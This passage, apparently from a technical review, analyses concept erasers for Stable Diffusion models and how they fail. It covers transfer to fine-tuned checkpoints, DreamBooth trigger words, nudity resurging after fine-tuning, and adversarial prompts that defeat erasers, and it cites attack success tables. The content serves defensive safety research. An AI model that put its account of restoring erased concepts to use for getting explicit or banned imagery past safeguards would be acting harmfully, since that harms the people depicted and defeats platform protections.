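A simplified example shows when increasing the eraser's strength can work. Let the concept signal be how far a prompt for the concept shifts the denoiser's prediction. On the base model, the signal is 1.0 and the eraser contributes −1.0, leaving a signal of zero.

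If a fine-tune raises the concept's signal to 1.6 in the same direction, the eraser leaves 0.6 at normal strength (γ = 1). Setting γ to 1.6 cancels the signal exactly. Setting it to 2 overshoots by 0.4, which pushes the picture away from the concept and may distort it.

Now suppose the fine-tune also turns the signal by 30 degrees, because the model has learned a different way of drawing the concept. The part that still lies along the eraser's direction is 1.6 × cos 30° = 1.39. The part at right angles to it is 1.6 × sin 30° = 0.8, which no value of γ can remove. The total left over is

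√((1.39 − γ)² + 0.8²)

The table gives the distance from a prediction with no concept in it.

| Derived model's signal | γ = 1 | γ = 1.39 | γ = 1.6 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, same direction | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1.6, turned by 30° | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.01 |

Raising the eraser's strength corrects for a change in the size of the concept's signal, but not for a change in its direction. In the second row, doubling the strength from 1 to 2 moves the prediction slightly further from a clean one. Whether a remainder of 0.8 would be visible depends on the concept, since erased concepts tend to reappear abruptly once the signal passes a threshold.

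SPM's correction in each layer, γ(v_reg · x)v_sig, has the same limits. If the fine-tune makes the concept harder to detect, v_reg · x shrinks, and a larger γ can compensate. A larger γ can also match a stronger concept, but it only scales v_sig and can't change its direction. In a real denoiser, which has many layers, the interactions described by the second-order expansion can change the direction of the combined correction, but nothing ensures that the change helps.

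A distributor could tell the two problems apart by testing the eraser at several strengths γ on the derived model and counting how often the concept appears. If the count falls to nearly zero as γ rises, the problem was mostly size. If the count levels off well above zero, or the images degrade before it gets that low, direction is the more likely cause. Doubling γ was enough on the Arthur prompt, which suggests the problem there was size.

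### Fitting the correction to the derived model

One way around the direction problem is to work out the correction from the derived model itself. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) describes AdaVD, which does this by projection. In outline, it takes the value vectors in the denoiser's cross-attention layers and removes the part that points along the concept:

v − (v · u)u

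Here u is a unit vector in the concept's direction. The formula removes a signal of 1.6 as fully as one of 1.0, because the amount subtracted grows with the signal. If the software computes u with the derived model's weights, the formula also accounts for a change in the concept's direction in those layers.

The AdaVD paper includes sample images from three community checkpoints, with Tom Cruise erased from Realistic Vision, SpongeBob from DreamShaper and Pikachu from Chilloutmix, while Bruce Lee, Pooh Bear and Little Pony still appear. None of the checkpoints' makers is known to have trained their model to strengthen the concept being erased. Removing Pikachu from Chilloutmix is a much easier test than removing nudity from it.

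Chen and colleagues deal with a different source of the concept. They point out that existing erasers target the image model, while many users add a personalised LoRA on top. Someone can misuse an innocent LoRA of a person's face to make explicit pictures of that person. LoRAShield therefore edits the LoRA before a platform publishes it. For a layer with weights W and a LoRA change ΔW, it looks for an edited change ΔŴ that makes

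(W + αΔŴ)c_target ≈ (W + αΔW)c_safe

where α is the LoRA's strength, c_target is the encoded prompt for the unwanted concept, and c_safe is the encoding of an opposite or neutral prompt. A second term keeps ΔŴ close to the original LoRA. W appears on both sides, so the edit allows for however strongly that particular checkpoint responds to the target.

The results were good on all three checkpoints. The table shows the NudeNet scores before and after editing.

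| Checkpoint | 3D rendering LoRA | Pixel art LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 0.67 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 0.63 → 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.74 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.09 |

Editing took about 14 seconds per LoRA. Chen and colleagues checked many of the remaining detections by eye and found that NudeNet had misclassified them.

They then tested whether a second LoRA could bring the nudity back on DreamShaper. Adding one that alters people's clothing raised the edited LoRA's score from 0.02 to 0.08, and the unedited one's from 0.63 to 0.70. The correction mostly held against a change it had not been fitted to, but the change was mild. The protection is also part of the LoRA, so a user who unloads the file removes it along with the style or face. This makes it useful for the person depicted in a LoRA, but it can't make the underlying checkpoint safe.

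### The price of more suppression

An SPM has two strength settings, η and γ. The trainer chooses η before training, and changing it afterwards requires retraining. The person generating images chooses γ or lets the software set it from the prompt.

In principle, η gives the eraser a margin for stronger concepts. To move the base model's prediction for the target, ε_tar, to the training goal, ε_sur − η(ε_tar − ε_sur), the eraser has to shift it by

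−(1 + η)(ε_tar − ε_sur)

With η at 1, an eraser that met this goal perfectly would remove twice the base model's signal, so a fine-tune could double the signal before any of the concept appeared. Real erasers probably remove much less, because they are limited by both the second loss, which protects other concepts, and the use of a rank-one change.

Lyu and colleagues trained Snoopy erasers at four values of η and tested them on v1.4. The first row shows the CLIP score for Snoopy (lower is better), and the second shows the percentage of images that CLIP labeled as the surrogate instead of Snoopy (higher is better). The other rows show FID for concepts that should not change.

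| Measure | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP score | 57.49 | 55.48 | 52.86 | 50.59 |
| Snoopy, labeled surrogate | 18.13% | 20.12% | 31.75% | 41.38% |
| Mickey, FID | 27.06 | 28.39 | 28.90 | 29.80 |
| SpongeBob, FID | 30.44 | 30.75 | 32.41 | 33.75 |
| Pikachu, FID | 18.90 | 18.61 | 21.40 | 22.29 |
| Dog, FID | 9.76 | 10.11 | 11.65 | 12.57 |
| Legislator, FID | 6.50 | 7.40 | 8.66 | 10.08 |

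Raising η from 0.5 to 10 lowers Snoopy's score by 6.9 points and increases the FID for every other concept. Mickey's rises by about 10%, and the legislator's rises by 55% from a very low starting point. FID on everyday captions rises only from 13.24 to 13.26. These side effects are modest, and even at η = 10, SPM changes Mickey far less than ESD does. A distributor who expects people to use an eraser on models that have strengthened the concept would probably do well to train it with η above the default of 1, though nobody has measured whether the stronger erasure carries over to those models.

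The returns diminish quickly. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 lowers Snoopy's score by 2.0 points, while raising it from 3 to 10 lowers the score by only 2.3. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ESD. It measured how far a model's images moved from the original concept as the erasure became stronger, and ESD's images moved less and less. This is because ESD steers the concept towards whatever the model draws for an empty prompt, and stronger edits change little once it gets there. SPM usually trains towards a similar goal. Methods that directly damage the model's knowledge of the concept kept moving the images at a steadier rate.

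Raising γ is easier, because any user can do it without retraining. But it also multiplies the eraser's unwanted responses to other concepts. Lyu and colleagues say that doubling γ for painters' styles doesn't compromise other concepts, and at that setting SPM disturbed other painters' styles less than ESD. They don't report the same test at normal strength, so it's unknown how much of SPM's disturbance came from the doubling.

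### Trigger words

DreamBooth creates a harder case because it can let a user request a character without naming it. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to draw Snoopy in response to a rare trigger word. The eraser learned on v1.4 to apply its correction to the name "Snoopy", and the trigger word did not refer to Snoopy in that model.

Facilitated Transport is likely to set a low strength for this prompt. If the trigger word shares no tokens with "Snoopy", the token score is zero, leaving only the CLIP similarity between the name and the prompt. If that similarity is 0.3, the strength γ is also 0.3. The detector v_reg may also respond weakly, say at 0.4 of its usual level, because the trigger word's text vector doesn't resemble the one for "Snoopy". The eraser then applies 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of its normal correction, which has almost no effect on a signal of 1.6.

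Switching off the rule and fixing γ at 1 would raise the correction to 0.4. Cancelling the whole signal would require a γ of 4, which would also quadruple the usual disturbance to every other concept the eraser responds to.

The real outcome could be somewhat better. SPM also modifies layers that process the image as it forms, and a partly formed Snoopy might activate the detector there whatever the prompt's wording. If the DreamBooth user trained the text encoder too, the trigger word's vector may have moved closer to the original name's vector, which would also help the eraser.

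Other erasers that rely on a name have a similar weakness. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) found that many different text vectors make v1.4 produce Van Gogh's style, including some not very similar to his name. ESD blocked the vectors near the name, but distant ones still produced his style. A trigger word could easily be one of the distant ones. *RealEra* (2024) trains on random vectors around the target's name to widen the protected area. This should help with closely related prompts, but an arbitrary trigger word may lie outside that area.

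Pham and colleagues propose an eraser that doesn't depend on the prompt. They fine-tune the denoiser to draw the concept with an empty caption, then subtract the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model:

θ₀ − α(θ_concept − θ₀)

The first test used a small model that draws handwritten digits from prompts made of eight numbers. After the model was fine-tuned to draw other digits in response to the prompt for zero, a search through a grid of prompts still found some that produced zeros with very high probability. Subtracting a task vector made zeros less likely across all the grids tested.

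The method's strength, α, is also hard to choose on Stable Diffusion. At lower values, prompts naming the concept no longer produced it, but other text vectors still did. Higher values suppressed those too but somewhat degraded unrelated concepts, an effect Pham and colleagues reduced by leaving some layers unedited. They choose α by testing it on the model they are editing, so a value chosen on v1.4 might be too low for a checkpoint whose maker has strengthened the concept. They didn't test transfer to such a checkpoint.

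No one appears to have published a test of a base-model eraser on a DreamBooth model that has its own trigger word for the erased concept. The closest experiments erase the concept first and apply DreamBooth afterwards. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used DreamBooth in this way to tie the erased concept to a new rare word, and found that the models could generate it again. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) includes SPM in a similar comparison and reports clear signs of recovery in several of the methods tested.

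Those experiments test persistence, so they may overstate how badly an eraser would transfer. A researcher could run the missing experiment simply by training a DreamBooth model on one character, loading the eraser for that character's name, and comparing prompts that use the name with prompts that use the trigger word, both with Facilitated Transport and with γ fixed at 1.

### How much suppression there is to transfer

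An eraser's protection may be weak even on its own base model, where the concept hasn't been strengthened. Fuchi and Takagi found that proper names were usually easy to erase on v1.4, whichever method they used, while everyday words such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult. Nudity is also a broad, everyday concept, and community models often strengthen it.

Adversarial tests are much harsher. Zhang and colleagues attacked several erasers on v1.4 with optimised prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, along with FID against real photographs.

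| Method | Van Gogh attacks | Van Gogh FID | Church attacks | Church FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 100% | 16.70 | 100% | 16.70 |
| SPM | 88% | 16.65 | 94% | 16.76 |
| ESD | 36% | 18.71 | 60% | 20.95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 16.96 | 6% | 18.06 |

SPM barely affects ordinary pictures but stops few of the attacks. ESD stops more of them but does more damage to ordinary pictures. AdvUnlearn, the retrained text encoder, does best on both concepts.

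The 88% and 94% failure rates matter when users are determined to get the erased concept, as some users of a model tuned for that concept will be. They don't measure how often SPM fails in ordinary use, where most people type a plain request. SPM withstood the attack on three of the 50 church prompts that Zhang and colleagues used. Even if the church eraser transferred perfectly to another model, we would expect it to do no better there.

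## Distributing a separate eraser or an already erased model

A developer can release an eraser as a separate file for users to load onto a finished model, or build it into a checkpoint that users then fine-tune and merge. Building it in means users don't have to remember to load it, but further training often weakens the erasure, even when the new images have nothing to do with the erased concept.

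### Why the order matters

If the eraser is merged into the weights before fine-tuning, fine-tuning can undo it, because the loss includes no penalty for bringing the concept back. An eraser loaded after fine-tuning keeps its exact values but has to work on weights that training has changed.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, tested both orders on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained nudity erasers as LoRAs, then fine-tuned the model on anime-style pictures with a second LoRA. In one version the eraser stayed attached during fine-tuning. In the other they detached it first and put it back afterwards:

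Attached: θ₀ + ΔE + ΔF

Loaded last: θ₀ + ΔE + ΔF*

Both use the same eraser ΔE. They differ only in the fine-tuning change, because ΔF was learned with the eraser present and ΔF* without it. The table shows the percentage of images with exposed body parts. SDD is an earlier eraser from the same group. The Danbooru pictures are suggestive, but the researchers checked by hand that no training image showed overt nudity.

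| Fine-tuning images | No eraser | ESD, attached | ESD, loaded last | SDD, attached | SDD, loaded last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Pokémon | 47.0 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Naruto | 53.0 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| Danbooru | 52.5 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 2.3 |

On average, ESD let through 17.1% when it stayed attached and 6.1% when loaded last. For SDD the averages were 29.1% and 1.8%.

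The "loaded last" columns also measure transfer, and they give failure rates, which Lyu and colleagues never reported for SPM. ESD cut nudity by 92% on v1.4 and by 84% on the Danbooru fine-tune. But these are easy cases, because each derived model was a light LoRA fine-tune of the same checkpoint the eraser came from, and none was meant to increase nudity. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an eraser would transfer to Chilloutmix.

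Training with the eraser attached seems to teach the second LoRA to undo it. When Kim and colleagues subtracted that LoRA from v1.4, the model produced less nudity, even for explicit prompts. In another test, they used DreamBooth to train LoRAs on five photos of sneakers, with and without the eraser attached, then generated images without the eraser. The LoRA trained with it gave 62% harmful images, and the other gave 32%. This suggests that a style LoRA trained on an erased model and shared by a hobbyist may strengthen the erased concept on ordinary models, though Kim and colleagues didn't try these LoRAs on other checkpoints.

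Erasure built into a model sometimes survives later fine-tuning. When ESD had changed weights throughout the model, a later LoRA fine-tune raised the share of images with nudity only from 1.80% to 2.28%. When both the eraser and the fine-tune were LoRAs, the share rose from 0.74% to 5.78%.

### How much comes back

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the return of an erased concept during later training "concept resurgence". They tested seven erasing methods on v1.4 and v2.1. The targets were 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen concepts of the same general kind, leaving out the erased ones. For example, they trained a model that had lost 100 celebrities on pictures of other celebrities.

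The table shows how often automatic checks found the erased concept in v1.4's images, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
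| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects almost completely disappeared. With SalUn and SHS, the two methods not shown, about nine in ten celebrity images were also recognisable in the end. Resurgence can be quick, taking 20 training steps after MACE erased ten celebrities.

UCE had the most stable score. It uses a formula to edit the cross-attention weights so that a celebrity's name produces something general, such as "a person". But its stability doesn't mean much, because UCE had barely suppressed the unsafe content to begin with and failed on two-thirds of the prompts.

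Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning images as seemingly unrelated to the erased concepts, but other celebrities are fairly close to the erased ones. The images used to tune a portrait model would be similarly close, while those used to tune a landscape model might not be. They also found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when prompted for a different one, such as a car in response to "airplane". A tester who uses only prompts that name the erased concept would miss this.

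*Erased but Recoverable* describes a test with training data less related to the erased concept. The researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used DreamBooth to fine-tune the model for 200 steps on four photos of a dog. The table shows attack success rates with ordinary, unoptimised prompts before and after fine-tuning. ResAlign and SHACE are methods designed to make erasure last.

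| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| SPM | 22% → 24% | 44% → 58% | 42% → 50% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

SPM's gun score rose only slightly after fine-tuning, but it had started at 22% and ended level with ESD's. Every gun score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 test prompts, so SPM's rise could come from a single image. Its scores worsened more on nudity and Van Gogh.

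The dog training came after the erasure, so these results don't measure transfer. Loading SPM onto a model already trained on the dog photos could give a different result. *Erased but Recoverable* also doesn't specify whether the researchers merged SPM into the weights or kept it as an attached adapter during fine-tuning.

Ordinary image-quality checks won't reveal the problem. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased copies of v1.5 on harmless captioned photographs. FID improved for all 11 erasure methods they tested, by 7.7 points for SPM, and images matched their captions at least as well as before.

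It is harder to tell how much safety those models lost. Alam and colleagues score robustness as 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmful output, so 0.5 means no change and a lower score means more harm. SPM scored 0.684 after full fine-tuning and 0.571 after LoRA fine-tuning, which by this formula would mean that harmful output fell slightly. Seven of the 11 methods scored above 0.5 in the full fine-tuning test, which fits poorly with the paper's description of frequent breakdowns. SPM scored lower after training on captions in Arabic (0.241), Spanish (0.246) and Hindi (0.209), but higher after training on French captions (0.756).

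### Why unrelated training can restore a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a much simpler denoiser, which has a single weight matrix W and no prompt. Its error on a noisy image is

Wxₜ − ε, with xₜ = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and α falls from near 1 to near 0 as the image gets noisier. Erasing a concept means setting W's output to zero along the concept's directions. The model then removes no noise along those directions, so training that reduces the denoising error can move W back toward its original values.

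They derive two lower bounds:

Gradient along the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − α) √κ

Change in W along them ≥ 2√(1 − α) √κ / (αλ + 1 − α)

κ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those in which the new images move the weights. λ is the largest variance of the new images along the erased directions. Suppose κ is 0.01 and α is 0.9, so the gradient is at least 0.063. If λ is 1, the change in W is also at least 0.063. If λ is 0.01, it is at least 0.58. When the new images vary little along the erased directions, the loss is nearly flat there, and a small gradient can move the weights a long way.

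κ is the smallest overlap with the concept among the fine-tuning directions, so if even one of them is at right angles to the concept, κ is zero and the bounds guarantee nothing. The bounds therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two sets of directions overlap at all.

Real erasers also differ from the one in this model. ESD and SPM steer "Snoopy" towards a surrogate and leave the denoiser able to remove noise, so later training has a smaller error to correct. Still, something similar seems to happen in practice. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an erased model on Pokémon pictures, nudity returned early in training, before the model had learned the anime style.

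### Training an erasure to last

ResAlign prepares the model for later training by simulating it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model during erasure and penalise any harmful ability that returns:

L = L_harm(θ) + aR(θ) + b[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

θ holds the current weights and θ_FT the weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_harm is low when the model is bad at denoising harmful images, R penalises changes on ordinary prompts, and a and b set the balance.

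The difficulty is working out how a change in θ would affect θ_FT, which normally means tracking every training step. Li, Gu and colleagues avoid this by treating θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + ½‖θ′ − θ‖²

where L_FT is the fine-tuning loss. The second term, part of what mathematicians call a Moreau envelope, reflects the fact that a short fine-tune ends close to where it started. The gradient then depends only on the final weights and the curvature there.

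Each simulation uses a random mix of images, learning rate, number of steps, optimiser and type of fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came from this variety. After fine-tuning on one test set, 22.66% of images for risky prompts were sexual when training included no simulation, and 18.26% when it included a fixed simulation. Varying the images lowered this to 3.22%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.86%.

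The next table compares ResAlign with two earlier methods on v1.4. For images generated from risky prompts, it gives the percentage in which NudeNet found sexual content. DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB are the harmless image sets used for fine-tuning.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 35.98% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.77% | 16.61% | 22.09% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83% | 10.38% | 29.75% |
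| ResAlign | 0.14% | 1.86% | 6.87% |

AdvUnlearn, the retrained text encoder, lost most of its protection after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder along with the denoiser to test a worst case, and did the same with erasers stored as adapters. A distributor who swaps in the encoder after fine-tuning would avoid that damage. ResAlign may have had an advantage on DiffusionDB because some of the images in its simulations were generated from other prompts in the same collection.

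ResAlign took about an hour to train on one A100 GPU. Li, Gu and colleagues ran it separately on Pony Diffusion, where the rate rose from 2.3% to 6.7% after LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. This shows that the method works on a heavily retrained model, but it doesn't show that an erasure made for SDXL transfers to one.

SHACE instead chooses where in the network to store the erasure. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary Stable Diffusion on five harmless subjects, such as a backpack and a toy car, and looked for heads whose outputs kept roughly the same direction and size. They then froze the 30 most stable heads in the cross-attention layers during erasure, so that the erasure had to be stored in the rest of the network. They reasoned that stable heads tend to drift back to their original behaviour during later fine-tuning, which would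 undo any erasure stored there.

Freezing heads clearly helped, but the evidence for choosing stable ones is weaker. With none frozen, the gun rate rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. It reached 6% with the 30 most stable heads frozen, and 4% with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable. Freezing the most stable heads worked better against adversarial prompts, with a rate of 16% compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. Anyone applying SHACE to a new base model has to identify that model's stable heads again.

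Neither method can reliably stop someone from restoring the erased concept by training on it. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE, like other erasers that edit weights, offers no general guarantee against this. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance to harmful training data difficult and perhaps impossible. When they fine-tuned ResAlign on explicit images and also pushed its weights away from their starting point, about 24% of the images it generated from risky prompts were sexual.

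*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) had already tried to block relearning by simulating fine-tuning on the erased concept. In Li, Gu and colleagues' comparison, it let through 11.28% after harmless fine-tuning on DreamBench++, compared with ResAlign's 1.86%, and took about 12 hours to train. Makers of models such as Chilloutmix want the concept, so the persistence scores from harmless fine-tuning don't apply to those models.

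### Who controls the eraser

An SPM for Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a 1.7 MB file. A distributor can fix a fault in it and publish a new version without reissuing any model. Correcting an erasure built into a model requires publishing another full checkpoint. Merging also weakens an erasure that is already in the weights, but a separate eraser keeps its full strength when a user loads it after the merge.

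A separate eraser works only if someone loads it. A hosted service can load it on every request, and its users can't switch it off. A person running a downloaded model can leave the file out, as Thorn's report on Civitai noted. Erasure built into the model takes more effort to remove, but not much more if the unerased original is still available for download.

Companies that fine-tune models for customers are probably best placed to use the load-last order. They could detach the eraser, train on the customer's images and reattach it before generating anything, as Kim and colleagues did. The customer would never receive the unerased weights. To follow the same procedure with a downloadable model, the developer would have to give hobbyists an unerased model and trust them to add the eraser later. This comparison is an inference from the experiments, and Kim and colleagues call their method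 an intermediate solution.

A developer could release both an erased checkpoint and a separate eraser to reload after fine-tuning. None of these studies tested that combination. If the original erasure survived fine-tuning, reloading the eraser would roughly double the correction and could damage neighbouring concepts. If fine-tuning had cancelled the original erasure, reloading the eraser might restore it. The right strength for the reloaded eraser would depend on how much of the original erasure had survived, so the developer couldn't set it in advance.

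Suriyakumar and colleagues also ask who is responsible when a user unknowingly restores an erased concept. A developer who knows that ordinary fine-tuning can do this should at least warn users, because the resulting model may look normal.

### What to publish with an eraser

No one has tested what release notes for an eraser should contain. Based on the experiments, a distributor would need to state:

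- The exact version of every checkpoint tested. "DreamShaper" alone isn't enough, because several different models share that name.
- The strength γ used on each checkpoint, and whether the software set it from the prompt. Loading an SPM as an ordinary LoRA turns that rule off.
- How often the concept appeared with and without the eraser, and on how many images. The prompts should include some that name the concept, some that only describe it and some that ask for something else.
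- How much the eraser changed related concepts, and which other erasers were loaded at the time.
- Whether users should load the eraser after fine-tuning and merging, and detach it before training anything new.

A result for one checkpoint may not hold for its descendants, so the distributor should repeat the test after each new fine-tune or merge. If the concept appears in none of 300 images from randomly chosen prompts, the true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Generating 300 images with the eraser and 300 without it takes roughly half an hour on one GPU, at the speed of about three seconds per image reported by Lyu and colleagues.
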